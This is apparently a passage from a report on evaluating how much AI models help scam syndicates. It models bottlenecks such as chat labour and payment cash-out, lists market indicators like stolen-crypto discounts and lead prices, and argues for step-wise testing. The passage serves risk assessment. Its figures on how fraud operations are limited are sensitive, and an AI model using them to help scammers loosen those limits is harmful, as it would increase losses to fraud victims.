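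The syndicate's score also depends on how sure the assessor is about its payment channels. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they can handle 400 victims. In that case, chat would be the limit, and the model would raise the number of victims by 23%, from 260 to 320. The expected uplift is 20% of 23%, or about 5%.

Now suppose a second model is no better at chat than the tools both groups already have, but increases payment capacity by 10%. The syndicate would defraud 220 people instead of 200, while the small group would gain nothing because it doesn't use all the payment capacity it has. A tester who tested only chat would rate the first model as more dangerous when used by either group, and would be wrong about the syndicate. For large groups that rely on bank accounts, a small improvement in cash-out may deserve more attention than a large one in chat.

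### Signs that the limits are moving

These results go out of date when the limits change, so assessors need indicators to track between tests. The figures below come from different operations and years and are only starting points.

| Indicator | Recent figure | Change to look for | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount on stolen cryptocurrency | 10% to 20% | A wider discount while volumes grow, which suggests a shortage of launderers | More seizures, which make buyers want more for the risk |
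| Price of a chat worker | Exit bills of $3,000 to $4,500 | A fall while theft grows, which suggests that software is doing more of the work | Workers left idle by raids |
| Price of a lead | About $1,000 per depositing victim | A rise, which suggests that fraudsters have capacity for more victims | Stricter rules for advertisers |
| Chats per worker | Dozens at once, or over 100 people a shift with AI tools | A rise with no fall in the share of victims who reach a closer | Higher quotas and worse conversations |
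| Size of fraud sites | About 300 people in one Myanmar division, 89 charged over a hotel in Vietnam | Smaller sites that take more money per person | Companies splitting up to avoid raids |

These changes are more informative together than alone. If workers became cheaper and leads more expensive while theft grew, chat labour had probably been a limit but was becoming less of one. If the discount on stolen coins also widened, cash-out was probably becoming the next limit. When police raid a site, they could help by recording how many conversations each worker had open and how many bank accounts were ready but unused.

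Forum discussions offer another early sign. Sundriyal and colleagues found that AI was first mentioned in Dread's banking community in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in its cash-out community in February 2025, 27 months after. The two communities had only eight mentions in total, while the hacking community averaged 19 per month following the release. A few dozen mentions in the cash-out community within several months would be a good reason to retest models on cashing out.

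### When the next limit loosens

A low score could mislead developers. The model in the example gave the syndicate no uplift only because the syndicate lacked payment channels. If the syndicate found enough channels to handle 400 victims a month, it would defraud 260 people a month without the model and 320 with it. The new channels would add 60 victims a month without the model and 120 with it, so a model that scored zero would double the damage from a change unrelated to AI.

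The same thing could happen if fraudsters used the earlier chat model alongside a later AI model that closes deals or helps them open accounts. Testing each new model on its own would miss this, so assessors should also test it together with the tools fraudsters already use.

Assessors can deal with much of the problem by publishing the result for each step along with the total, then recalculating the total with one limit loosened at a time. Similarly, OpenAI treats any single capability test result as a lower bound, because people may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

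The weight a developer should give these recalculated scores depends on whether it can change the safeguards after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten them when the indicators change. If a company releases a model for download, it can't take the model back, so before release it should consider which limits on fraud could plausibly loosen while people are still using it.

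Assessors could use this approach to justify almost any conclusion by assuming away enough limits, since every fluent model looks dangerous if closers and bank accounts are unlimited. They should have some evidence that a limit might loosen and estimate how likely that is, as in the 20% case above. They should also consider what other models fraudsters would have by then. If several equally good ones were available to download, withholding this one would protect few people. Keeping the syndicate's payment channels limited to 200 victims a month would still prevent the 120 extra thefts, whichever model the syndicate used.
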